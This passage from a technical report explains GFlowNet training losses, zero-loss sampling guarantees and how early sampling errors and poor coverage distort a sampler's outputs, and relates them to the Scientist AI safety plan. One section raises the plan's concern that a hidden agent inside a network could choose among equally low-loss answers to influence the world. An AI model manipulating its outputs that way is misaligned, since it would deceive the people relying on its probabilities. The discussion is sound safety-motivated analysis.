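### Three ways to check the flows

With 10³⁰ possible explanations, nobody can find the flows by adding up rewards from the ends. The network begins with arbitrary estimates, and training penalises estimates that contradict each other or the rewards. The penalty, called a *balance loss*, is the squared logarithm of the ratio between two quantities that should be equal, so it is zero when they agree.

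The loss uses logarithms because flows differ so much in size. The flow near the start can be exponentially larger than the flow near the ends, so if the loss used plain differences, errors near the start would outweigh all the others. With logarithms, an estimate that is double the correct flow adds the same amount to the loss wherever it occurs.

**Flow matching**, the loss from the original 2021 paper, compares the flow into a state with the flow out of it. For a state s with parents s″ and children s′, the condition and the loss are

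Σ F(s″ → s) = Σ F(s → s′)

L_FM(s) = [log( Σ F(s″ → s) / Σ F(s → s′) )]²

The first sum is over the parents and the second is over the children. At a finished explanation, R(x) replaces the outgoing flow. The network outputs only edge flows, and the forward policy follows from them.

**Detailed balance**, which *GFlowNet Foundations* introduced, compares two estimates of the flow along one edge. One starts from the parent and uses the forward policy, and the other starts from the child and uses the backward policy:

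F(s) P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) P_B(s | s′)

L_DB(s → s′) = [log( F(s) P_F(s′ | s) / (F(s′) P_B(s | s′)) )]²

R(x) also replaces F(s′) here when s′ is a finished explanation. This loss doesn't need a sum over parents and children, which can take a lot of computation when a state has many of them.

**Trajectory balance** compares two estimates of the flow along a complete trajectory s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ = x. The products below run over its steps, from t = 1 to n:

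Z ∏ P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) = R(x) ∏ P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ)

L_TB = [log( Z ∏ P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) / (R(x) ∏ P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ)) )]²

The left side of the condition is the total flow, Z, times the probability that the sampler follows this route. Z isn't known in advance, so the network learns it along with its other parameters. The right side is this route's share of the reward R(x). The shares, as fractions of R(x), add up to 1 over all the routes to x. So if the condition holds on every route, summing it over those routes gives Z × P(x) = R(x), where P(x) is the probability of drawing x by any route.

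| Loss | Where it checks | What the network outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | One state | Edge flows |
| Detailed balance | One edge | State flows, forward policy, backward policy |
| Trajectory balance | One complete trajectory | Z, forward policy, backward policy |

Suppose a network has learned the power-cut example perfectly, except that it chooses A and B equally often. A and B then each receive a flow of 4, but A should receive 2 and B should receive 6. Flow matching gives a loss of (log 4/2)² = 0.48 at A and (log 4/6)² = 0.16 at B. Detailed balance gives the same losses on the edges from the start to A and B. Trajectory balance gives 0.48 on both trajectories through A and 0.16 on both trajectories through B.

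These three losses are still standard. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers all of them and notes that researchers commonly either fix the backward policy to give all parents equal probability or train it with the same loss. The 2025 plan relies on the guarantee of exact sampling at zero loss, which holds for each of the three losses.

The trajectories used for training can come from any source that covers all the possibilities, not just the sampler's current policy. So researchers often mix in random steps to reach states the sampler would otherwise seldom visit.

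### The first experiments

Emmanuel Bengio's team first tested flow matching on a four-dimensional grid with eight positions in each dimension, or 4,096 cells. The sampler started in one corner and at each step either increased one coordinate or stopped. The reward was high in 16 separate regions near the corners and very low in between. The grid was small enough that the team could calculate the correct probability of every cell.

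The GFlowNet came close to those probabilities. A random-walk sampler needed exponentially more samples to reach a given accuracy, and it took much longer to find all 16 regions when the reward between them was lower. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also found all the regions, but more slowly. It did so only after the team greatly increased the bonus for varied behaviour.

The second task was to build small molecules from ready-made blocks, with up to 10¹⁶ possible states and between 100 and 2,000 choices at each step. The reward was another neural network's prediction of how strongly the molecule would bind to a protein. In a dataset of 300,000 molecules, only 233 scored above 8. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules above that score during training, only 39 of which were in the dataset. Its best thousand molecules were also more varied than those of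 the other methods, with an average similarity to each other of 0.44, compared with 0.59 for the random-walk method MARS and 0.62 for PPO.

The grid task is better evidence about sampling explanations than the molecule task, because the team could compare the GFlowNet's results with the correct probabilities. In the molecule task, the GFlowNet found many good and varied molecules, but there were far too many molecules to check whether each appeared as often as its reward warranted.

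### How the reward reaches the first choice

The correct flows are the same for all three losses, but the losses differ in how quickly a newly discovered explanation changes the first choice. Suppose the network has not yet drawn the storm explanation and estimates that all four explanations have a reward of 1. It therefore estimates that Z is 4 and that A and B each have a flow of 2, so it chooses each with equal probability. Then it draws the storm explanation, which has a reward of 5.

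With detailed balance, the error at first appears only on the last edge, from B to the storm explanation. The first edge balances, since half of 4 is 2, the current estimate for B. It becomes mismatched only after training on the last edge raises that estimate. With trajectory balance, the error is the gap between an expected flow of 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and a reward of 5. Correcting it immediately raises the probability of B, the probability of the storm given B, and the estimate of Z.

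With detailed balance, the correction to the first step of a two-step explanation arrives only one visit late. In a long explanation, the correction has to pass back one state at a time, which is why Whitammer and colleagues proposed trajectory balance.

A single trajectory can't show which step was at fault, because the loss depends only on the product of the step probabilities. Comparing trajectories reveals the fault. In the earlier case, where a trained network chose A and B equally often, both trajectories through B had too little flow and both through A had too much. Raising the probability of the storm given B would make the cable less likely, and changing Z would reduce the errors for one first piece but increase them for the other. The only change that removes all four errors is to choose B more often.

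To test the effect of length, Whitammer and colleagues trained samplers to write strings of 120 bits. The samplers wrote between 1 and 10 bits at a time, so a string took between 12 and 120 steps, while the rewards stayed the same. With flow matching, the sampler's probabilities matched the rewards better when there were fewer steps, as one would expect if information about the reward reached the early choices poorly. At every step length, the match was closest with trajectory balance. On a task of designing short proteins that kill microbes, trajectory balance raised the average reward of the best hundred designs from 0.78 to 0.85, and the average difference between those designs from 12.6 to 18.4.

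Whitammer and colleagues acknowledge that the slow route backwards is only one of the factors that shape the network's early choices. A single neural network handles all the states, so training on a late state can also change its choices at early ones. The sampler also visits early states far more often than any particular late state.

Trajectory balance also has a drawback. Its feedback for the first choice depends on everything the sampler happened to do afterwards, so it varies a lot from one trajectory to the next. Ahn, in *Generative Flow Networks for ML Researchers*, even argues the opposite, that early steps get a weak signal from trajectory balance and direct feedback from detailed balance. Detailed balance does give the first choice its own feedback, but it does so by comparing the choice with an estimate of what lies ahead. As the storm example shows, this feedback is no use until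 the estimate is roughly right.

Sub-trajectory balance is a compromise between detailed balance and trajectory balance. In *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022) apply the same kind of check to every stretch of a trajectory, of which a ten-step trajectory has 55. A setting, λ, controls how much the longer stretches count, and at its extremes the method becomes detailed balance or trajectory balance. In their experiments, training with intermediate values reached the target distribution in fewer steps, and the method worked on longer trajectories and rarer rewards than earlier losses did.

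### How this differs from imitating text

A language model also chooses one piece at a time, with probabilities that depend on the prefix. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) uses a language model as the forward policy of a GFlowNet. The network generates text the same way in either role, but it is trained differently.

An imitation-trained model learns from a collection of human texts. For a text with tokens y₁, …, y_T, training maximises

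Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. As *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) sets out, the prefix in training always comes from the human text, whereas in use it comes from the model.

Imitation takes some account of what follows the first piece. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this training is exact maximum-likelihood estimation, because by the chain rule the sum of the stepwise log-probabilities is the log-probability of the whole text. A perfect imitator would also give each opening a total, the share of human texts that begin that way. This total reflects how often people write something, whereas the flow in a GFlowNet reflects how well the explanations score. Suppose 60% of written accounts of power cuts begin with a fault in the house, because the fuse box is the easiest thing to check. A perfect imitator would begin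 there 60% of the time, while a GFlowNet with the rewards in the table would do so 25% of the time.

GFlowNets and imitators also differ in how they learn to choose the first piece. Imitation training compares the model's first choice with what a person wrote first, regardless of what the model would write next. Trajectory balance trains the first choice together with the rest of the explanation the network produced, using the reward for the finished explanation. If an opening keeps leading to poor explanations, the GFlowNet learns to choose it less often.

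Imitation can fail even before a model starts building on its own mistakes. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a simple planning task on which Transformer and Mamba networks failed to learn to predict the next token accurately, even when trained on correct prefixes. The task was easy to learn in other ways, and they found preliminary evidence that training the networks to predict several tokens ahead fixed the failure.

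For text, P_B is 1, so the trajectory-balance loss takes a simple form:

L_TB = [log( Z ∏ P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) / R(x) )]²

*f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) extends it to a family of losses for tuning GFlowNets and language models. In this setting, where each text has only one route, GFlowNet training is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards variety.

A model that imitates human text has a clear advantage because it can copy good openings from that text. A GFlowNet has to find its own, and Ahn considers this search the hard part of training, since reducing the loss on any given trajectory is fairly easy.

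## Does exact flow matching remove the drift?

Exact flow matching removes drift from the explanations taken over many runs. If the balance loss is zero on every possible trajectory, a GFlowNet produces each finished explanation with probability proportional to its reward, and here that probability is the explanation's posterior probability. But each run still commits to its first piece, so an answer based on one run can be far from what the evidence supports.

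### The zero-loss theorem

Whitammer and colleagues prove this for trajectory balance, in both directions. Correct flows give a loss of zero on every trajectory, and a loss of zero on every trajectory gives correct sampling. The second half is the one that matters for drift. It comes from adding up the trajectory-balance condition over all the routes to a finished explanation x, which gives

Z × P(x) = R(x)

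Taking x apart piece by piece always follows one of these routes back to the empty explanation, so the backward probabilities sum to 1 and drop out. The probabilities P(x) also sum to 1, so summing over all finished explanations gives Z = Σ R(x). Z is a free parameter during training, but at zero loss it must equal the total reward. Each explanation therefore appears with probability R(x) / Σ R(x).

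The result extends to the other two losses. Multiplying the detailed-balance conditions along a trajectory cancels every intermediate flow and leaves the trajectory-balance condition. Flow matching leads to detailed balance because the network's edge flows determine both policies. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) uses the same proof for a sampler that must avoid a given set of objects. At zero loss, that sampler never produces those objects and draws all others in proportion to their reward.

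The loss must be zero on every trajectory, including those that training never sampled. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) explains that an average loss of zero guarantees this only if every trajectory has some chance of being sampled during training.

In the power-cut example, the four explanations have rewards of 1 (fuse), 1 (wiring), 5 (storm) and 1 (cable). If training never includes the storm, the other three trajectories balance perfectly as long as each has probability 1/Z, which is possible for any Z of at least 3. With Z = 3 the sampler never produces the storm explanation, and with Z = 30 it produces it 90% of the time. Both samplers have a training loss of zero, but the correct probability is 62.5%, which requires Z = 8.

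### Why continuing from its own prefix is correct

Suppose there is only one order in which the sampler can build each explanation, as with text written from left to right. The flow through a prefix s is then the total reward of all the finished explanations that begin with s. The probability of extending s to s′ is

P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) / F(s) = (total reward of explanations beginning with s′) / (total reward of explanations beginning with s)

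Dividing the top and bottom by Z turns both totals into posterior probabilities. The ratio is the posterior probability that the explanation begins with s′, given that it begins with s. This is the conditional probability that the chain rule requires, so a sampler with zero loss can safely build on its own earlier choices. It also enters each branch with the right probability.

When an explanation is a set of statements, several routes can lead to the same set, so a state's flow can be less than the total reward of the finished objects reachable from it. "GFlowNet Foundations", by Bengio and colleagues, gives an example in which a state has a flow of 4, but the finished objects reachable from it have rewards totalling 6. The remaining flow reaches those objects by other routes. In the earlier example with a storm, a tree and a cable, the posterior probability of a storm was 50%, but the sampler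 began with the storm only 25% of the time because it sometimes added the tree first.

Each step still has a correct conditional probability, but the network is jointly sampling an explanation and an order for assembling it. It samples finished explanations in the right proportions. However, the probability that it adds a particular statement first is not the probability that the statement is true.

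### What a single run reports

Suppose someone asks whether the neighbours have also lost power. The probabilities in the last column are invented.

| Explanation | Posterior | Chance that the neighbours have lost power |
|---|---|---|
| A fuse blew | 12.5% | 5% |
| The wiring failed | 12.5% | 5% |
| A storm brought down a line | 62.5% | 95% |
| Workers cut a cable | 12.5% | 75% |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the posterior, gives the right answer, 70%. A single run instead gives 95% with probability 5/8, 75% with probability 1/8 or 5% with probability 1/4. The single-run answer therefore has a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, even with a perfect sampler.

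The first choice accounts for 97% of that variance. Runs that place the fault in the house give 5%, while those that place it in the street give 92% on average.

Separate calls to the sampler give independent explanations, so averaging over n runs divides the standard deviation by √n. The standard deviation falls to 12 points with 10 runs, 3.8 with 100 and 1.2 with 1,000. Ten runs can still mislead, because about one time in eighteen all ten would place the fault in the street and the average would be around 92%.

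If the first step has only a few options, an operator can save runs by starting one from each opening and weighting the results by the openings' probabilities. With two openings, at 25% and 75%, the standard deviation is 5.6 points, compared with 27 for two ordinary runs. This method is impractical when there are thousands of possible openings.

For a guardrail, the hardest case is an unlikely explanation under which an action would be disastrous. If that explanation has a posterior probability of 1%, even a perfect sampler has a 37% chance of never drawing it in 100 runs. A 95% chance of drawing it at least once requires about 300 runs, or about 3,000 if its probability is 0.1%. An average over a few explanations can therefore be falsely reassuring even if there was no error in training.

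The 2025 plan could avoid much of this computation because its inference machine learns to give the average directly. The numbers above apply to the 2026 redesign when it averages over sampled statements, if the draws are independent.

### No way back within a run

Once the sampler places the fault in the house, it can no longer reach the storm explanation. At zero loss, a quarter of the runs should start this way, so this is not a mistake. If the network placed the fault there too often, only more training could correct it, because an ordinary run doesn't compare finished explanations with their rewards.

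Whitammer and colleagues describe a procedure that does go back. It uses the backward policy to remove several pieces from a finished explanation, then the forward policy to add new ones. They derive a balance condition for the resulting paths and suggest using them to explore during training. The same kind of search could also escape an opening at run time, but it would be a random walk among explanations, with some of the slowness that GFlowNets are meant to avoid.

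The theorem also assumes that the sampler generates its own opening. If a user starts the explanation with "the fault is in the house", every explanation will place the fault there, and the answer about the neighbours will be 5%. That answer is correct given that location, but it is a poor answer to the original question if the user was only guessing.

When explanations are sets, forcing the sampler to start with a particular element can distort the result, even if the user knows that element is true. Suppose the only two finished explanations are {storm, tree} and {storm, tree, rust}, where "rust" means that the line's fastening had rusted. Both have a reward of 2, and the backward policy treats all parents equally. Both explanations include the storm, so learning that there was a storm should leave each at 50%. But a perfect sampler that starts from "storm" produces the shorter one 60%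 of the time. Normally, runs that start with "rust" bring the overall split to 50% because they always produce the longer explanation, but forcing every run to start with "storm" excludes them.

Bengio and colleagues address this with flows that depend on the starting state, so each possible starting point has its own correctly calculated totals. Learning these flows is a different training task, and reaching zero loss on the ordinary task does not produce them.

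### What temperature does to the first choice

Designers often train a GFlowNet on the reward raised to a power β, so that it produces high-reward objects more often. A higher power is called a lower *temperature*, a term from physics. Squaring the four rewards in the power-cut example changes them from 1, 1, 5 and 1 to 1, 1, 25 and 1. The probability that the sampler starts with the street rises from 6/8, or 75%, to 26/28, or 93%. With a power of 4, the probability of starting with the street is 99.7%, and as the power grows, the probability of the storm explanation approaches 100%.

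This drift is by design, and the sampler draws from the wrong distribution even when the loss is zero. With squared rewards, the answer about the neighbours becomes 88% instead of 70%, and averaging over more runs only brings the estimate closer to 88%. The runs also agree with each other more, with a standard deviation of 23 points instead of 38, so the output looks more certain as it moves away from the posterior.

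Raising the power can also change which opening the sampler chooses most often. The earlier third opening has ten explanations, each with a reward of 1. If we add it back with the original rewards, the sampler chooses it 10/18 of the time, or 56%, and the street 33%. After squaring, the third opening falls to 26% and the street rises to 68%. Squaring leaves the ten explanations' total reward at 10, but a single explanation with a high reward now counts for far more.

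Language models usually apply temperature separately at each step. Squaring the probabilities of the three openings and rescaling them would raise the new opening from 56% to 71%, because it compares the openings' totals. So the two kinds of temperature can push the first choice in opposite directions. Using a step-by-step temperature during training only to try unusual trajectories doesn't change the target, so the theorem still holds.

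Results on sharpened rewards are weak evidence about sampling from a posterior. Whitammer and colleagues used a power of 3 for bit strings and antimicrobial proteins, and tried powers from 4 to 16 for molecules. Those powers make sense in a search for good candidates, but a Scientist AI would need a power of 1 wherever it uses its samples to calculate a probability. The 2025 plan notes that changing the temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimiser, which may help find one strong explanation or proof. A Scientist AI would have to keep such a search separate from the averaging.

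### Does a unique solution leave no room for choice?

The 2025 plan uses the theorem in an argument about safety. Bengio and colleagues worry that if several answers to a query had equally low loss, a hidden agent inside the network could choose among them to influence the world. They want each query to have exactly one correct probability, so that any other answer would increase the loss. In the redesign, they formally require the training objective to be zero for the posterior and positive for everything else.

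For an ordinary query, the argument works, because the prior, the data and the question determine a single probability. A network with zero loss cannot lower the answer about the neighbours from 70% to 65%, however it works internally.

Zero loss does not determine the order in which the system builds an explanation unless the designer fixes the backward policy in advance. The order doesn't affect the explanation's final probability, but people who read the parts in that order may give more weight to the first ones.

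The exception that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge concerns contradictory conditions. The probability of Y given X is

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the objective. The same gap can occur while a GFlowNet builds an explanation. If every explanation that begins with a certain prefix has zero reward, the balance conditions don't determine how to continue from that prefix. A perfect sampler never reaches such a prefix by itself, but a user could supply one.

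Very unlikely conditions also cause trouble. Suppose X has a probability of two in a billion, and Y is true in half of those cases. The correct probability of Y given X is 50%, but an error of just one in a billion in P(X and Y) could turn it into 0% or 100%. The plan therefore has the guardrail reject queries with impossible conditions and allows it to reject queries with very unlikely ones, particularly when harm could result.

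These queries can be hard to recognise because two statements can contradict each other in a way that only a long proof would reveal. In the 2026 redesign, Bengio and colleagues accept that such deductions can take a lot of computation, and they do not assume that the Predictor will find them. The plan's safety measures can also produce contradictory queries. According to the 2025 plan, the answer is undefined if the stipulation that the AI has no contact with the world is inconsistent with the training data.

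A unique posterior doesn't always settle which answer to release, either. For example, a forecast of a bank's collapse might help cause one. If the system publishes a probability of 5%, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are correct once published. The 2025 plan describes this problem, and the redesign deals with it by treating publication as an intervention, so the Predictor has one correct answer for each forecast that the system might publish. Software outside the network then chooses among the self-consistent forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit, though somebody still has to decide what those criteria should be. If no forecast is self-consistent, the software can publish one that comes close.

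The unique solution is also only as good as the reward, which at full scale would be an estimate, possibly made by the inference machine itself. A GFlowNet that matched a faulty reward perfectly would sample explanations in proportion to that reward, including its errors.

Finally, the loss determines a single distribution only when it is exactly zero. Hu and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not explain what happens in practical training, which may stop at a small positive loss. At any such loss, one sampler may start in the house too often and another in the street too often, so the loss alone doesn't show which error a sampler has.

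## How far does an early error carry when training is imperfect?

An error in the first choice affects every finished explanation, and nothing later in the run reduces it, while an error in a later choice affects only the runs that reach that point. In the power-cut example, the sampler should place the fault in the house (opening A) 25% of the time and in the street (opening B) 75% of the time. It could choose A 60% of the time and do everything else correctly, or it could choose its openings correctly but, after A, name the fuse 85% of the time instead of 50%. Each error makes one probability 0.35 too high.

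| | Correct | A chosen too often | Fuse named too often after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a fuse blew | 12.5% | 30% | 21.25% |
| A: the wiring failed | 12.5% | 30% | 3.75% |
| B: a storm brought down a line | 62.5% | 33.3% | 62.5% |
| B: workers cut a cable | 12.5% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Chance that the neighbours have lost power | 70% | 40% | 70% |

The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign. With unlimited samples, no probability averaged over the sampler's explanations can be wrong by more than this distance. The faulty first choice produces a distance of the full 0.35 and lowers the answer about the neighbours from 70% to 40%. The faulty second choice produces a distance of 0.25 × 0.35, or about 0.09, because only a quarter of the runs reach it. It does not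 change the answer, since a blown fuse and failed wiring imply the same thing about the neighbours.

An error of 0.35 after B would add 0.75 × 0.35, or 0.26, to the final error. When each explanation has only one route, an error at a single state contributes the probability of reaching that state times the size of the error there. If the sampler is off by 0.35 after both openings, the total is 0.09 + 0.26 = 0.35, the same as for the faulty first choice. A network that makes the same error at every late state can therefore end up as far off as one with a single wrong probability at the opening.

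### Surplus flow

In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result. They start with a network whose flows balance perfectly and send a surplus δ from some state to one of its children. Let q be the combined posterior probability of all the explanations reachable from that child, and p the posterior probability of the least likely one. The total variation distance (TV) then satisfies

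δ/(Z + δ) × (1 − q) ≤ TV ≤ δ/(Z + δ) × (1 − p)

In the power-cut example, Z is 8. A surplus of 7 through A raises A's share of the flow from 2/8 (25%) to 9/15 (60%), and the formula gives a distance between 0.35 and 0.41. The actual distance is 0.35, the lower limit, because the later steps divide the surplus correctly. It would reach the upper limit if the whole surplus went to the fuse.

The same relative error changes the sampler's distribution far more when it occurs near the start. Suppose the sampler has ten options at each of three steps, and all thousand explanations are equally good. Doubling the flow into one first-step option shifts the distribution by 0.08, while doubling the flow into one finished explanation shifts it by 0.001. The detailed balance loss on the faulty edge is 0.48 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect that the early error has 80 times the effect.

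The theorem covers one surplus in an otherwise perfect network. Hu and colleagues point out that it does not bound the error of a network with faults everywhere.

Da Silva and colleagues also measured how the detailed balance loss varied along trajectories early in training. Early steps dominated the loss in two of four tasks, building evolutionary trees and building sets. They then divided each edge's loss by the number of finished objects reachable from it, which gives early edges less weight even though errors there do more harm. This sped up training on those two tasks and made little difference on the other two. A possible reason is that detailed balance gives early choices little useful feedback until the late edges are roughly right.

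The weighting doesn't help everywhere. In *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) tested it on a four-dimensional grid with 16 positions per side. The weighting came last of seven methods, with a total variation distance of 0.94, compared with 0.14 for ordinary detailed balance.

More training can't remove every error, because some networks can't represent the correct choice. Graph neural networks, which many GFlowNets use to process partly built graphs, sometimes can't distinguish two possible additions and must give them equal probability. In one test by da Silva and colleagues, two such additions led to graphs with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The sampler chose each half the time, an error of 0.4 that never shrank. When the sampler was also given the graph each addition would produce, it learned the correct probabilities. If this problem happened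 with two possible first steps, the error would carry over to every explanation that began with either one.

### Small errors in the same direction

Suppose that at each of ten steps, the sampler gives the next piece of some explanation 80% of the probability it should. The explanation then appears 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, times as often as it should. If the explanation's posterior probability is 1%, a guardrail would need about 2,800 draws for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once, instead of about 300.

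Trajectory balance and detailed balance give very different losses in this case. Trajectory balance squares the log error of the whole product, (10 × log 0.8)², which is about 5.0. Detailed balance squares each step's log error separately, and the ten squares add up to about 0.5. Researchers often average over the steps, which gives about 0.05. A training chart could therefore show a loss of only 0.05 while the network generates an explanation about one-ninth as often as it should. In general, when n equal errors point the same way, the trajectory balance loss is n times the sum of the step losses.

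Errors in opposite directions cancel. If five steps are off by a factor of 0.8 and five by a factor of 1.25, the product is correct. The trajectory balance loss is then zero, while the step losses still add up to 0.5. The zero is appropriate for this explanation, which appears as often as it should. But the probabilities at each state must sum to one, so the errors affect other explanations. Suppose the power-cut sampler chooses A 31.25% of the time and, from there, the fuse 40% of the time. The fuse explanation appears in 12.5% of runs, which is correct, but the wiring explanation appears too often, in 18.75%, and the storm and the cable appear slightly too rarely. With Z at its correct value of 8, trajectory balance penalises those three explanations but gives the fuse a loss of zero.

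The detailed balance loss can also be positive when the sampling is perfect. If the network's choices are all correct but it underestimates the flow through one intermediate state, the edges into and out of that state fail to balance, but the finished explanations still appear in the right proportions.

### From a small loss to a small error

Lei and colleagues prove that if the trajectory balance loss is at most c² on every trajectory, then

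TV ≤ 1 − e^(−2c)

The proof starts from each trajectory's flow, which is within a factor of e^c of its target. Summing over trajectories preserves this bound, so it also holds for the flow into each explanation and for Z. Dividing the flow into an explanation by Z shows that the explanation appears at least e^(−2c) times as often as it should. The total variation distance equals the combined shortfall across explanations, so it is at most 1 − e^(−2c), which is about 0.18 for c = 0.1.

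If the loss is instead at most c² on every step of a trajectory with up to n steps, the limit is 1 − e^(−2nc). With ten steps and c = 0.1, the limit is 0.86, which guarantees very little. Bringing it back down to 0.18 requires c = 0.01. The extra factor n appears because the errors at each step might all have the same sign and add up.

Nobody can check the loss on 10³⁰ trajectories, so Lei and colleagues also derive a certificate from samples. It needs one set of trajectories from the sampler and another from the correct distribution. If each set has 1,000 trajectories and every loss is at most 0.05², the total variation distance is below about 0.11 with 95% confidence. The second set requires draws from the posterior, and anyone who could make those would not need the GFlowNet. For large problems, Lei and colleagues replace the posterior with a list of the best objects found so far. The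 certificate then covers only the objects on that list, unless they hold nearly all the reward.

A large loss, however, doesn't always mean a large error. In the earlier example of a thousand equally good explanations, suppose the network has learned 999 perfectly but treats the last as if its reward were a millionth of the true value. The distribution is off by only 0.001, yet the loss on that explanation is (log 10⁻⁶)², or about 191. Lei and colleagues show that such spikes in the loss can destabilise training when a sampler discovers something new.

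Hu and colleagues prove a bound that uses the average loss instead of the worst one. In slightly changed notation, it is

D ≤ V √(2CL)

- **D** is the *symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the sampler's probabilities P(x) and the posterior π(x). It is the sum of (P(x) − π(x)) × log(P(x)/π(x)) over all explanations. It is zero when the two agree, and grows without limit as the sampler neglects an explanation that the posterior favours.
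- **L** is the expected training loss, which Hu and colleagues define as half the average squared mismatch. √(2L) is therefore the typical size of a mismatch on the training data.
- **V** is the total difference between how often the sampler follows each trajectory and how often it should. For trajectory balance it is at most 2. The other two losses count states or edges instead, so for ten-step explanations V can be as high as 20.
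- **C** is the coverage factor. For each trajectory, divide its share of the difference V by its share of the training data. C is the largest of these ratios.

The proof starts by writing the log ratio of the sampler's probability of following a trajectory to the target probability as the sum of the mismatches along that trajectory, plus a constant. The theorem uses the symmetric divergence because adding the divergences in both directions cancels the constant. This leaves a sum of mismatches, each weighted by the difference between how often the sampler and the target visit that point. Training weights the mismatches differently, and C accounts for the change from one set of weights to the other.

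For trajectory balance, combining the argument with Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler bound on the total variation distance, ½√(2CL). A typical mismatch of 0.1 guarantees a distance of at most 0.05 if C is 1, but the same guarantee requires a typical mismatch of 0.01 if C is 100.

Hu and colleagues also prove how quickly training reduces the error. After T updates, the expected loss is at most a constant times (ε² + 1/T), and the expected divergence is at most a constant times (ε + 1/√T). Halving the 1/√T term takes four times as many updates. Longer training doesn't reduce ε, which measures the part of the mismatch that no small change in the network's parameters could reduce. It is zero for a lookup table with a separate entry for every choice, but its size for a large neural network is unknown.

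These results assume that coverage stays good throughout training. The source of training trajectories may change as the sampler learns, but only slowly enough that no change undoes the progress of the last update. If a separate objective trains the backward policy, the policy's changes must quickly shrink toward zero. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to check coverage and the other conditions in practice, particularly for neural networks. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so researchers can't use it to determine how long to train a Scientist AI.

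### Errors outside the training data

GFlowNets often train on their own samples, so the less often a sampler chooses an opening, the less it trains on that opening. The next table shows what happens as the power-cut sampler chooses A more often, assuming it trains only on its own samples, always makes the second choice correctly, and sets Z to the value that minimizes average loss.

| Chance of choosing A | Total variation distance | Average trajectory balance loss | Coverage factor C | Divergence D | Hu and colleagues' limit on D |
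|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (correct) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.98 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 0.74 | 0.32 | 50 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 500 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

Between the third row and the last, the loss falls from 0.98 to 0.06 although the sampler gets worse. In the last row, a trajectory through B has a loss of about 64, which would produce a strong correction, but only one draw in a thousand passes through B. The limit on D still holds because C rises as the loss falls. But C depends on the correct distribution, so nobody can calculate C in a real problem to detect that something is wrong.

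The updates don't account for this effect. According to *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, the sampler that supplies the trajectories usually depends on the current policy, but each update is calculated as if the sampler were fixed. The update adjusts the probabilities along the trajectories already sampled, without factoring in how that adjustment will change which trajectories are sampled next.

Training can also fail when it covers most of the possibilities. In *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025) trained a sampler to build sets of a fixed size, using trajectories that never included one particular element. Most sets leave out any given element. With sets of three from 32 elements, for example, 29 out of every 32 sets do. The training trajectories covered 90.62% of the finished sets, but the sampler still failed to learn the right distribution.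 It succeeded when some training steps were random, which gave every element a chance of being included. An explanation made of statements has the same structure, and a statement that is never tried in training could be the one that matters for safety.

Some popular measures of quality don't detect such errors. Researchers often count the high-reward objects a GFlowNet finds, or compare its average reward with the average under the correct distribution. Da Silva and colleagues tested these measures on two variants that provably sample from the wrong distribution, because nothing forces the flow into a finished object to equal its reward. Both variants scored 100% on the average-reward measure, while an ordinary GFlowNet that had learned the right distribution scored 94% on one task and 81% on another. The variants also found more high-reward objects. A sampler that favours high-reward objects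 too strongly does well on both measures, so neither is good evidence that a GFlowNet samples from a posterior.

Da Silva and colleagues propose a better measure, *flow consistency in subgraphs*. It takes a small batch of finished objects, rescales the sampler's probabilities and the rewards so that each sums to one within the batch, calculates the total variation distance between them, and averages the result over many batches. On two tasks small enough to check, its rank correlation with the true distance was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and it took up to a thousand times less computation. In the power-cut example, a batch containing the fuse and the storm would reveal the fault in the last row of the table, but a batch without the storm would not. In their implementation, the batches come from trajectories sampled with a fixed policy, so the measure can miss anything that policy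 almost never produces.

### Finding the missed openings

The usual remedy is to mix random steps into training. In theory this gives every trajectory some chance of being sampled, but the chance can be tiny. Suppose there are ten options at each of ten steps, a tenth of the steps are random, and the sampler no longer picks an opening that leads to one good explanation. A random first step picks that opening 1% of the time. The sampler hasn't been trained on what follows, so it has a one-in-ten chance of picking each of the nine remaining pieces correctly. It therefore finds the explanation about once in 100 billion tries.

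*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly training can go on a very simple problem. The sampler moves along a chain of 100 states and can stop at any of them. The first and last states have a reward of 101, and the others have a reward of 1. The correct probability of stopping immediately is therefore 101/300, or 34%. An untrained sampler that stops half the time at each state almost never gets far, and learning about the nearby reward makes it even less likely to continue. When trained on its own samples, it first reached the far end after about 190,000 trajectories. Until then, the rewards it had found implied a 51% chance of stopping immediately, which was too high because it left out the reward 99 steps away.

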